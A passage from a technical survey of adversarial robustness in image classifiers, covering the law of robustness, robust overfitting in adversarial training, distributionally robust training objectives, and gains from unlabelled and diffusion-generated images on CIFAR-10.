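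Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues likewise found that removing wrong labels is not enough for robustness. They also point to how ordinary training tends to find simple boundaries that pass close to the data. In one experiment, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, then combined its outputs into broader classes. It had a lower robust error than a network trained directly on the broader classes with the same images.

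### How many parameters smooth fitting takes

A network can fit its training data without having small wrong regions if its output changes slowly enough. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. If a network outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at each training example, depending on the label, an attacker must move a training input by at least $1/K$ to change the output's sign.

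Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting $n$ examples smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension, while merely fitting them takes about $n$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, smooth fitting takes about 154 million parameters, ignoring constants. The law covers many kinds of models, as long as their weights aren't too large. It applies to input distributions with the kind of concentration found on a sphere, and to mixtures of such distributions.

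*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the concentration assumption and studies functions that fit noisy data from any distribution on a bounded space. It proves that a neural network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ such examples has a Lipschitz constant at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. With a fixed number of parameters, more training examples therefore make smooth fitting harder.

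They also give a lower bound on the slope, of order $n^{1/d}$, for the worst distributions, and it applies however many parameters the model has. In a $d$-dimensional cube, $n$ evenly spread points have neighbours at a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$. If noise gives two neighbours different labels, a function that fits both must change steeply between them. In two dimensions, a million examples force a slope of about 1,000. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so this bound gives no reason to expect steep functions on images.

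These laws do not bound the robust error on fresh inputs. A function can have a large Lipschitz constant because of one steep region that few test inputs are near, and a smooth function can be wrong almost everywhere. Having $nd$ parameters also doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth function. The laws don't apply to a learner that doesn't fit the noise in its training labels. Bubeck and Sellke do connect their result to test error by interpreting it as a generalization bound for smooth functions. If a class has too few parameters to fit noise smoothly, a smooth function from it that does well on the training data has probably learned a real pattern.

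More recent work has built on the laws and looked for links to robust generalization. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the laws from squared loss to a family that includes common classification losses. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may act as a form of overparameterization because it combines many classifiers instead of enlarging one, but they don't claim that the two are formally equivalent.

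### Fitting noise when an attacker moves test inputs

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, bound the error under attack directly instead of the Lipschitz constant. In regression, the learner predicts a number. Each training value is $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, where $f^*$ is a smooth function and $\xi$ is noise. For an estimate $\hat f$, the loss under attack is

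$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_r(X)}\big(\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

Without an attacker, a learner can fit every noisy training value with almost no increase in test error. It can take a good smooth estimate and change it only at the training points, which new inputs almost never match exactly. But an attacker can move a test input onto any training point within distance $r$, where the estimate is off by all the noise in that point's value.

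Peng and Yang prove that every estimate that fits the noise closely pays for this, whatever the architecture. When $nr^d$ is small, the best worst-case loss is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+nr^d,$$

where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$. The last term is roughly the expected number of training points within the attacker's reach, and it disappears for learners that needn't fit the noise.

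With $d=2$, $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, the sum is $0.0001+n^{-1/2}+0.0001n$, ignoring constants. It falls until $n$ is about 300 and then rises. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Once $nr^d$ reaches about 1, which here takes about 10,000 examples, the loss no longer tends to zero, and it grows like $\log(nr^d)$ as more are added.

The estimate can stay close to the training values and still avoid this. If it is allowed to miss each one by up to a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the best rate under attack is the same as with no fitting requirement. The largest of $n$ Gaussian noise values is also of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the estimate rarely has to follow the noise.

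In a simulation with one input coordinate, 80 training examples and a noise variance of 0.5, Peng and Yang compared methods that fit the data to different degrees. These are the median losses over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Largest allowed miss at a training point | Loss without attack | Loss at $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at training points | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
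| Same, adjusted at training points | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network with smallest weights | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows use the same estimate away from the training points, so they have the same loss without an attacker. They differ only in how closely they fit the training points, and at $r=0.05$ the closest fit more than triples the loss. The network's figures are less certain because its results varied widely between repetitions.

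*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds a similar effect in linear regression. When the estimate fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights, its ordinary loss can go to zero while its loss under attack grows without limit, even though the true function is robust.

Peng and Yang argue that their theory helps explain why neural networks are vulnerable, but it does not apply directly to photographs. The extra term comes entirely from noise in the training values, and most image labels are correct. The term is also negligible for inputs that fill a cube with 3,072 dimensions, because at $r=8/255$ practically no training image would be within the attacker's reach of a test image. As with mislabelled examples, the networks' errors would have to extend well beyond the training points, or the images would have to lie much closer together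 than the theory assumes.

Classification needs more smoothing under attack than regression does. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, the best classifier's cells were never narrower than about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues note that for regression a width of order $r$ (about 0.01 here) is enough. A small error in a regression estimate changes the loss only slightly, but a small error in a classifier can create a new boundary for the attacker to exploit.

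## Overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training finds and corrects errors that ordinary training leaves near the training examples. It can remove almost all such errors around the training images, yet an attacker may still find errors near half of the test images.

Schmidt and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 in 2018, before they turned to the Gaussian model. They trained a wide residual network, a large convolutional network, against PGD. Under attack, it classified nearly all training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, which the paper calls an error, but that must be a mistake. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

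The 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time, and researchers have since passed it. The near-perfect fit still narrows down the causes, because it shows that optimization worked, at least on the training set, and that the architecture could represent a classifier that withstands PGD on almost all 50,000 training images.

The attacker's strength may still explain the gap, because a classifier can fit a small training sample under attack even when no classifier does well on fresh examples under the same attack, as in the earlier threshold example. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Montasser takes the gap as a sign that adversarial training and uniform convergence alone may not guarantee robust learning.

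### Robust error that rises during training

The network at the end of adversarial training is usually not the best one that training passes through. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust test error from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first drop, the robust test error reached 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every data set they tried:

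| Data set | Attack radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and the ImageNet figure fluctuated widely. The rise on CIFAR-10 was smaller against a Euclidean attacker, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

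The distribution, the attacker and the architecture are the same at both points in training, so the Bayes error and the unavoidable error added by the attack and the model class are too. The whole 8.2-point rise on CIFAR-10 is therefore excess robust error. A shortage of data alone doesn't explain the rise, since the network had lower error earlier with the same 50,000 images. The 43.2% error at the best epoch could be any mixture of these terms.

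The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Choosing that epoch on the test set would understate the error, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best epoch on the test set.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the improvement later methods seemed to achieve. Zhang, Xing and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, apparently a large improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best epoch to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, with the same architecture and attack, reached 42.3% at its best epoch.

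Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Penalties on large weights gave ResNet-18 a final robust error of 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the penalty. Cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better than early stopping alone, with an error of 40.2%.

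Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the rise in robust error but didn't prevent it, and the error at the best epoch got worse. Widening the network lowered the robust error both at the best epoch and at the end of training, but a large gap between the two remained. This overfitting differs from the textbook kind, in which a model with too many parameters does worse than a smaller one.

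Robust error still rose during training in more recent measurements. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust error rose from a best of 47.1% to 54.8% at the end of training. For a wide residual network, it rose from 44.4% to 51.2%. Both architectures date from 2016, and the gap may be different in today's most robust networks.

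### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

One explanation is that the network memorizes noise in examples it can't learn in any other way. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for such examples among the training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random starts per method. They then counted the training images that all 60 networks, each taken at its best epoch, misclassified under attack. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,697 and 1,559 for two wide residual networks.

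Larger networks classify most of these images correctly, so Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not corrupted and that the limit lies in what a small network can represent. This doesn't quite follow, because a larger network could have memorized a wrong label by its best epoch. In the MNIST experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, an adversarially trained network fitted most of the randomized labels. Some of the 5,217 images may be mislabelled.

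The paper's theory describes how such images could cause a student network to overfit during distillation. Each artificial image has several patches, one containing a signal that identifies the class and the others containing random noise. A few training images have a kind of signal that the student can't represent, so it can fit their labels only by memorizing their noise.

Whether it does so depends on the teacher. Let $z$ be the student's output on an attacked example and $a$ the teacher's output on the clean version, both positive when they favour the true label. An output $t$ gives the true label the probability $q(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The derivative of the training loss with respect to $z$ is then

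$$q(z)-q(a).$$

On an image that the student can't classify, $z$ is near zero and $q(z)$ is near $1/2$. If the teacher's probability $q(a)$ is also near $1/2$, the derivative is near zero and training barely changes the student. If $q(a)$ is 0.99, the derivative is about $-0.49$, and each update raises $z$ until $q(z)$ is also 0.99. The student can reach that probability only by fitting the noise. Plain adversarial training replaces $q(a)$ with 1, so the derivative never reaches zero.

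Lee and Chung prove that a confident teacher leads this student to memorize noise that eventually outweighs the signal it has learned, and that an uncertain teacher suppresses this effect. In an experiment with real images, the student overfitted less when the teacher was a copy of the same network from its best epoch, and more when the copy came from the last epoch. This result is consistent with the theory, as is the high adversarial variance of students with overconfident teachers described earlier.

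This may not be the whole explanation. The theorem covers at most on the order of $\log d$ unlearnable images, which is about 8 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, while ResNet-18 had 5,217. The number of such images also seems to matter less than one would expect. It fell by two thirds from ResNet-18 to the smaller of the two wide networks, but in Liu and colleagues' measurements the rise in robust error shrank only from 7.8 to 6.8 points.

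### An attack that adapts to the classifier

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, propose a different explanation, based on the fact that the attack at test time is not the one the network trained against. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the results of adversarial training on two independent samples $S_1$ and $S_2$ of the same size. Write $R(f,g)$ for the average loss of $f$ on $S_2$ after an attacker has perturbed $S_2$ to do the most harm to $g$. Since $S_2$ is new to $f_1$, the expected value of $R(f_1,f_1)$ is the expected test loss under attack. The expected value of $R(f_2,f_2)$ is the expected training loss. The difference between them is

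$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[R(f_1,f_1)-R(f_1,f_2)\big]}_{\text{adversary shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[R(f_1,f_2)-R(f_2,f_2)\big]}_{\text{ordinary overfitting on perturbed data}}.$$

The adversary shift can't be negative, because no attack degrades $f_1$ more than the one optimized against it. The other term is the gap that ordinary training would have on an already perturbed sample. This interpretation requires a saddle point, meaning that $f_2$ must also be the best classifier for the fixed perturbed examples.

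In a small example, a learner sees one training value and has to guess a number. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the value, and an attacker can shift the value by up to $r$ in either direction. The best guess is the training value, which gives a training loss of $r^2$. If a fresh value lies at a distance $D$ from the guess, the attacker pushes it further away and the loss is $(D+r)^2$. The gap between the two losses is $D^2+2rD$, where $D^2$ is ordinary overfitting and $2rD$ is the adversary shift. With $D=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, these terms are 0.04 and 0.20, so most of the gap comes from the attacker's ability to adapt.

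Bennouna and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that adversarial training generalizes worse than ordinary training, but it compares adversarial training with ordinary training on perturbed data, not clean data. The saddle point exists for convex losses such as logistic regression, but may not exist for neural networks. The theorem also concerns classifiers that have finished training, so it doesn't explain why test error starts to rise after the learning rate drops.

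They also noticed that the robust test loss kept rising after the number of test errors had roughly leveled off. The network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of overfitting.

Another possible explanation for robust overfitting is the sharpness of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. Where the surface is sharp, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and a fit to the training images may not carry over to new ones. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The known remedies listed by Liu and colleagues include weight smoothing and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. But a remedy can work without acting on the cause. Early stopping also works, and it is compatible with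 every explanation here.

### One budget for the attack and one for the sample

The objective of adversarial training allows for the attack but treats the training sample as if it were the true distribution. Bennouna and colleagues add a separate allowance for sampling error. Let $\hat P_n$ be the training sample with weight $1/n$ on each example. Leaving aside a third budget for training examples that someone has tampered with, their objective is

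$$\min_f\ \max_{Q',\,Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f,x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_\infty(\hat P_n,Q')\le r,\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma.$$

The transport constraint lets the attacker move each input by up to $r$ without changing its label, which turns the sample into $Q'$. The divergence constraint then allows any distribution $Q$ that could plausibly have produced $Q'$ as its sample. Kullback–Leibler divergence fits here because the probability that $n$ draws from $Q$ look like $Q'$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|Q)}$. When $\gamma=0$, the objective reduces to adversarial training, and when $r=0$, it protects only against sampling error.

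Liu and colleagues use the same structure but replace $W_\infty$ with a Wasserstein distance that limits the average movement. This gives the attacker more freedom, as in the earlier comparison of the two distances.

### The inner problem on four examples

For a fixed classifier, the inner maximization has two steps. The attacker perturbs each example to get its attacked loss $\ell_i$, and then the examples receive new weights $p_i$ that make the weighted loss as large as the budget allows:

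$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n p_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1}{n\,p_i}\le\gamma.$$

The solution has the form $p_i=c/(u-\ell_i)$, where $u$ is larger than every loss. The two constraints determine $c$ and $u$. Examples with a higher loss get more weight, but no weight falls to zero, because that would make the divergence infinite.

Take a classifier on a line and four training examples. The margin $m$ of an example is its distance from the boundary, negative if it is on the wrong side, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An attacker with $r=0.5$ lowers every margin by 0.5. With $\gamma=0.1$, the numbers are:

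| Margin | Clean loss | Attacked loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 0.168 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.176 |
| 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.25 | 0.190 |
| −1.0 | 1.313 | 1.701 | 0.25 | 0.466 |

The average clean loss is 0.489. The attack raises it to 0.673, and the new weights raise it to 0.972. The last increase, about 0.30, is an allowance for sampling error whose size follows from the chosen $\gamma$, not an estimate of how far this sample is from the true distribution. The objective therefore includes separate allowances for the two kinds of error without measuring them.

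For each small batch of images, the training program runs PGD, solves for the weights, and updates the network with each image's gradient multiplied by its weight. The exact formula of Bennouna and colleagues can also put weight on the worst conceivable example, which may not be in the sample. Their program uses the worst example in the batch instead.

Liu and colleagues' average budget would let the attacker leave three of the four examples unchanged and move the misclassified one by 2.0. The average loss before any reweighting would then be 0.92 instead of 0.673. To find such perturbations, their program maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved. It raises $\lambda$ when the average movement in a batch exceeds $r$ and lowers it otherwise.

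### What the guarantee covers

Both papers prove that the training objective is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss under attack on fresh examples. In Liu and colleagues' version, the learner trains with transport radius $r+\tau$, for some $\tau>0$, to get a guarantee at radius $r$. With probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m(\delta)},$$

the bound then holds for all settings of the network's weights at once. The scale $\delta$ shrinks with $\tau$, and $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ it takes to cover all possible examples. The number of weights doesn't appear, which is unusual and attractive for large networks. But the number of balls does, and it can be enormous.

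With $\gamma=0.1$ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the guarantee is empty unless $m(\delta)\log(4/\delta)$ is below 5,000. Liu and colleagues argue that the condition is less strict than it looks, because images vary in far fewer directions (about 26 for CIFAR-10) than they have pixels. Even so, covering a 26-dimensional cube at $\delta=0.1$ takes $5^{26}$ boxes, or about $10^{18}$, so the guarantee would need more than $10^{19}$ images.

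The programs also differ from what the theorems assume. Both solve for the weights within each batch, which never gives a larger loss than reweighting the whole sample would, so the bound may not hold for the loss they minimize. The theorem of Bennouna and colleagues requires a positive budget for tampered examples, but their experiment on robust overfitting sets it to zero. They report, however, that the training loss stayed above the test loss in their experiments with small, partly mislabelled training sets, which none of the competing methods achieved. The support for these objectives therefore comes from such experiments rather than from the proofs.

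### Results

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at $r=8/255$. These are the test errors, with the robust ones measured by a 10-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Standard error at the end | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.2% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| Average transport budget only | 16.1% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 16.1% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
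| Liu and colleagues | 16.7% | 48.1% | 51.4% |

The budget for sampling error roughly halves the late rise in robust error, while the average transport budget alone removes little of it. Part of the improvement arises because both methods with two budgets have a higher robust error at their best epoch than adversarial training does. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, Liu and colleagues' method still had the lower error at the end of training, at 55.9% against 58.4%.

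The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues' method ended with a robust error of 76.9%, compared with 78.1% for adversarial training. Bennouna and colleagues' method ended slightly worse than adversarial training, at 78.9%.

Neither method beats early stopping. In the table, adversarial training at its best epoch has a robust error of 47.1%, more than 4 points below the final error of either alternative. In Bennouna and colleagues' replication of the 2020 experiment, their method ended at 49.6%, while early stopping reached 46.9%. They acknowledge this but argue that the error changes so steeply around the best epoch that early stopping may be unreliable on smaller data sets.

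If $\gamma$ protects against sampling error, it should help most when data are scarce. Bennouna and colleagues found this pattern without an attacker when they trained on 5% to 50% of CIFAR-10. The evidence is less clear under attack. Against a weak Euclidean attack, their method had a robust error of 18.5% with the full training set, compared with 20.2% for adversarial training. With a quarter of the images, the errors were 33.0% and 33.8%, so the advantage was smaller with less data.

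The success of reweighting is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Lee and Chung's explanation. If overfitting came from pressure to fit unlearnable images, giving extra weight to the images with the highest loss should make it worse. The benefit may come from the other images. Their weight falls once the network has fitted them, so training does less to make the network even more confident about them.

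### The price of a second radius

The extra computation adds little time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Bennouna and colleagues measured 2.75 minutes per epoch instead of 2.60, because the weighting problem depends only on the number of images in a batch. For a small network on MNIST, where the rest of training is fast, an epoch took more than four times as long.

Choosing the budgets is harder. The value of $r$ can be based on the expected attack, although the guarantee requires a somewhat larger one in training. There is no comparable guide for $\gamma$, because the theorem is informative only at values far too large to use. A larger $\gamma$ reduces overfitting but lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 84.8% at $\gamma=0$ to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$ in Liu and colleagues' tests. They chose $\gamma=0.1$ as a compromise.

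In practice, one has to try several values and compare them on held-out images. At 2.75 minutes per epoch, a run of 200 epochs takes about nine hours, and testing every combination of four values for each budget takes about six days. The held-out images also can't be used for training. Bennouna and colleagues set aside 30% of the training data to choose each method's parameters when they compared attack settings. Early stopping also needs held-out images, but Rice and colleagues used only 1,000 of them and a single training run.

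## What more training data changes

Early stopping improves the network trained on a fixed set of images, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining robust error comes from the size of that set. A more direct test is to change the number of training images while keeping the attack the same. Schmidt and colleagues did this by shrinking three data sets. Later researchers enlarged CIFAR-10, first with unlabelled photographs and then with computer-generated images.

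### Training on part of the data

Schmidt and colleagues drew random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with equal numbers of examples from each class. Each subset contained all the smaller ones, which makes neighbouring sizes easier to compare. On every subset, they trained some networks normally and others to resist PGD attacks at several radii, then attacked them all with 20 steps of PGD. They kept only the best result for each subset size and test radius, so the curves come closer to the best result achievable with each amount of data than any single network's results would.

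On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy took far more images with an attack than without one. This comparison can exaggerate the effect of sample size, because the robust error may level off at a higher value than the standard error. Suppose the standard error is $0.05+n^{-1/2}$ and the robust error is $0.25+n^{-1/2}$. The estimation error, $n^{-1/2}$, is the same in both, but reducing the total error to 0.30 takes 16 examples without an attack and 400 with one.

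Comparing how soon each error curve levels off is safer, because an attack that added a fixed amount of error would raise the robust curve without delaying it. Only SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, was large enough for this comparison. Standard accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did, so the attack seems to have increased the amount of data needed on SVHN, as it does in the Gaussian model.

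### Images without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a training set. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner needs them only to lower its standard error. It can use unlabelled images to measure and reduce its boundary susceptibility, the chance that a perturbation changes its prediction. Such changes cause most of the robust error of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

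In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, the classifier learned from one labelled input has a robust error of 53% but almost never mislabels a clean input. It will therefore almost certainly label three new inputs correctly. Averaging all four examples then lowers the robust error to 0.03%, just as four true labels would. This procedure is called self-training, and the labels it produces are called pseudo-labels.

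Self-training also works with a much worse first classifier. If that classifier mislabels a fraction $q$ of clean inputs, then averaging $m$ pseudo-labelled inputs gives weights of roughly

$$(1-2q)\,\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,g',$$

where $g'$ is again a list of standard Gaussian variables. Wrong labels shrink the signal and leave the noise as large as before. The learner therefore needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many inputs as it would with true labels, which is 1.6 times at $q=10\%$ and nine times at $q=1/3$. (The formula ignores a slight pull toward the first classifier's own weights, which arises because that classifier errs on inputs whose noise misleads it. In high dimensions this pull is small compared with $\mu$.)

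Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a theorem. Let $n_0=\sigma^4/d$, the quantity that governs standard accuracy in this model. If $r^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, then:

- $n_0$ labelled examples give an expected standard error of at most $1/3$.
- $4r^2\sigma^2$ labelled examples give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%.
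- $n_0$ labelled examples and $288r^2\sigma^2$ unlabelled ones also give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%.

The extra examples that robustness requires can therefore all be unlabelled, though with a larger constant. Uesato and colleagues prove a matching result for the setting where one example is enough for standard accuracy. In that setting, one label and on the order of $r^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

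According to Carmon and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) instead uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model that direction is $\mu$, because the noise is the same in all directions and the two class centres lie at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The method then needs labels only to decide which centre belongs to which class.

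Unlabelled inputs help less when some come from the wrong source. If only a fraction $a$ of them come from the two classes and the rest are noise, the signal in the average is multiplied by $a$. The learner then needs $1/a$ times as many relevant inputs, or $1/a^2$ times as many inputs in total. At $a=1/2$, the total is four times as large.

### How much unlabelled photographs help

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick the 50,000 most promising additional images for each of the ten classes from that collection, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. They used an ordinary network to assign pseudo-labels to these 500,000 images, then trained a wide residual network with TRADES on both the CIFAR-10 training set and the new images. Its robust error at $r=8/255$ was 37.5%, compared with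 44.6% for the original TRADES network. The standard error also fell, from 15.1% to 10.3%.

If the attacks came close to finding the worst perturbations, at least 7 points of the earlier 44.6% were therefore excess robust error, whatever caused the rest. But the extra images reduce robust error only when the training is designed for robustness. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 550,000 images for ordinary training, the network had a standard error of 3.6% and misclassified every attacked image.

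Two experiments tested how much the missing labels matter. SVHN has a core set of 73,000 training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled, so Carmon and colleagues could compare training with and without the extra labels. At $r=4/255$, the robust error was 24.7% with the core set alone, 14.0% with unlabelled extra images and 13.6% with labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues kept only 4,000 of CIFAR-10's labels. Adding 32,000 unlabelled training images lowered the robust error from 67.5% to 45.9%, and adding the same images with their true labels lowered it to 44.5%. By these figures, the unlabelled images gave about 94% of the improvement that the labelled ones did, slightly less than the "over 95%" that Uesato and colleagues claim.

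The benefit of adding more data shrinks as the dataset grows. With 100,000 extra CIFAR-10 images, Carmon and colleagues got about half the improvement they got with 500,000. But they warn that they could not tune the training settings equally well at every size, which makes the trend hard to judge.

### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset over offensive content. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with artificial images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. They trained it on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, used an ordinary network to pseudo-label its output, and mixed a million generated images with the real ones. The robust error of a wide residual network fell from 45.6% to 39.3%. With 100 million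 generated images and a larger network, the robust error was 33.9%.

The benefit of generated images is harder to explain than the benefit of new photographs. A generator trained on 50,000 images adds no information about the distribution $P$ beyond those images and the assumptions built into its design, so the improvement must come from making better use of the same sample. Similarly, in the Gaussian model, a better learning rule cut the robust error from 53% to about 14% with one training example. Some of the error in adversarial training that seems to come from too little data is therefore due to a weakness of the learning method.

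Even crude artificial images help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million blurry images from it. Adding them lowered the robust error by 0.9 points. The paper gives conditions under which a network of unlimited capacity could learn as well from generated images as from real ones:

- The ordinary network labels all real images correctly.
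- The generator never produces an unreal image that lies within $r$ of a real one but gets a different label.
- Every kind of real image has some chance of appearing.

The generated images needn't occur in realistic proportions if the network has enough capacity. A network of limited capacity uses part of it on unrealistic images, so the generator should match $P$ as closely as possible. An experiment with an artificial "true" distribution supports this. When 99% of the training images were blurry Gaussian samples and the other 1% covered all ten classes, a large network's robust accuracy was 17 points higher than a small one's.

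Gowal and colleagues also investigated what makes some artificial images more useful than others. They took 10,000 images from each source and used the internal features of a standard network to find each image's closest match among training images, test images and other images from the same source. For images blended by mixup, the closest match was a training image 90% of the time and a test image only 4% of the time. For images from the diffusion model, the figures were 29% each. Mixup images stay close to the training images, which may be why mixup had done so little to reduce robust overfitting.

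On ImageNet, whose original training set is far larger than CIFAR-10's, adding generated images lowered the robust error by only 0.9 points, from 55.6% to 54.7%.

### Overfitting disappears, then the curve flattens

Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training method but switched to a newer diffusion model (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023). Its images were closer to real ones by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is zero when they match. The best network had a robust error of 29.3% on CIFAR-10.

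They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. These are the robust test errors under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | At the best epoch | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 200,000 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 1 million | 36.7% | 36.5% |
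| 50 million | 35.5% | 35.5% |

Robust overfitting accounts for 9 points without generated images and disappears with 500,000 of them. This fits the view that the late rise comes from memorizing individual images. A network that draws 35,000 generated images per epoch from a pool of 500,000 trains on each one only about 28 times in 400 epochs, so it has less opportunity to memorize them.

At the bottom of the table, the robust error falls by only about one point from a million images to 50 million. A curve that flattens like this as $n$ grows may only show that the network or the training time has become the limit, not that the error is nearing the optimum. The same network reached 32.7% with 20 million generated images when Wang and colleagues trained it six times as long with larger batches, and the 29.3% came from a larger network. In the runs in the table, the network drew at most 16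 million generated images in total, so it never saw most of the largest set.

### A formula for unlimited data

To find out where the error would level off if everything grew together, one can fit a formula to many training runs and extrapolate. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10 at $r=8/255$. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each run used every image only once, so that $D$ counted distinct images. For perfectly realistic images, their formula for the test loss is

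$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The fit determines $A$, $B$, $E$ and the two exponents. For less realistic images, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID.

These terms correspond roughly to those in the decomposition of robust error. The term in $N$ is the error from a limited model class, the term in $D$ is estimation error, and $E$ contains the Bayes error and the error the attack adds. The match is imperfect because $L$ is the TRADES loss, which mixes clean and attacked performance, and because $E$ also includes any optimization error that remains with larger networks and more images. If the generated images are imperfect, $E$ also includes the generator's errors, since even an unlimited number of such images would not determine $P$.

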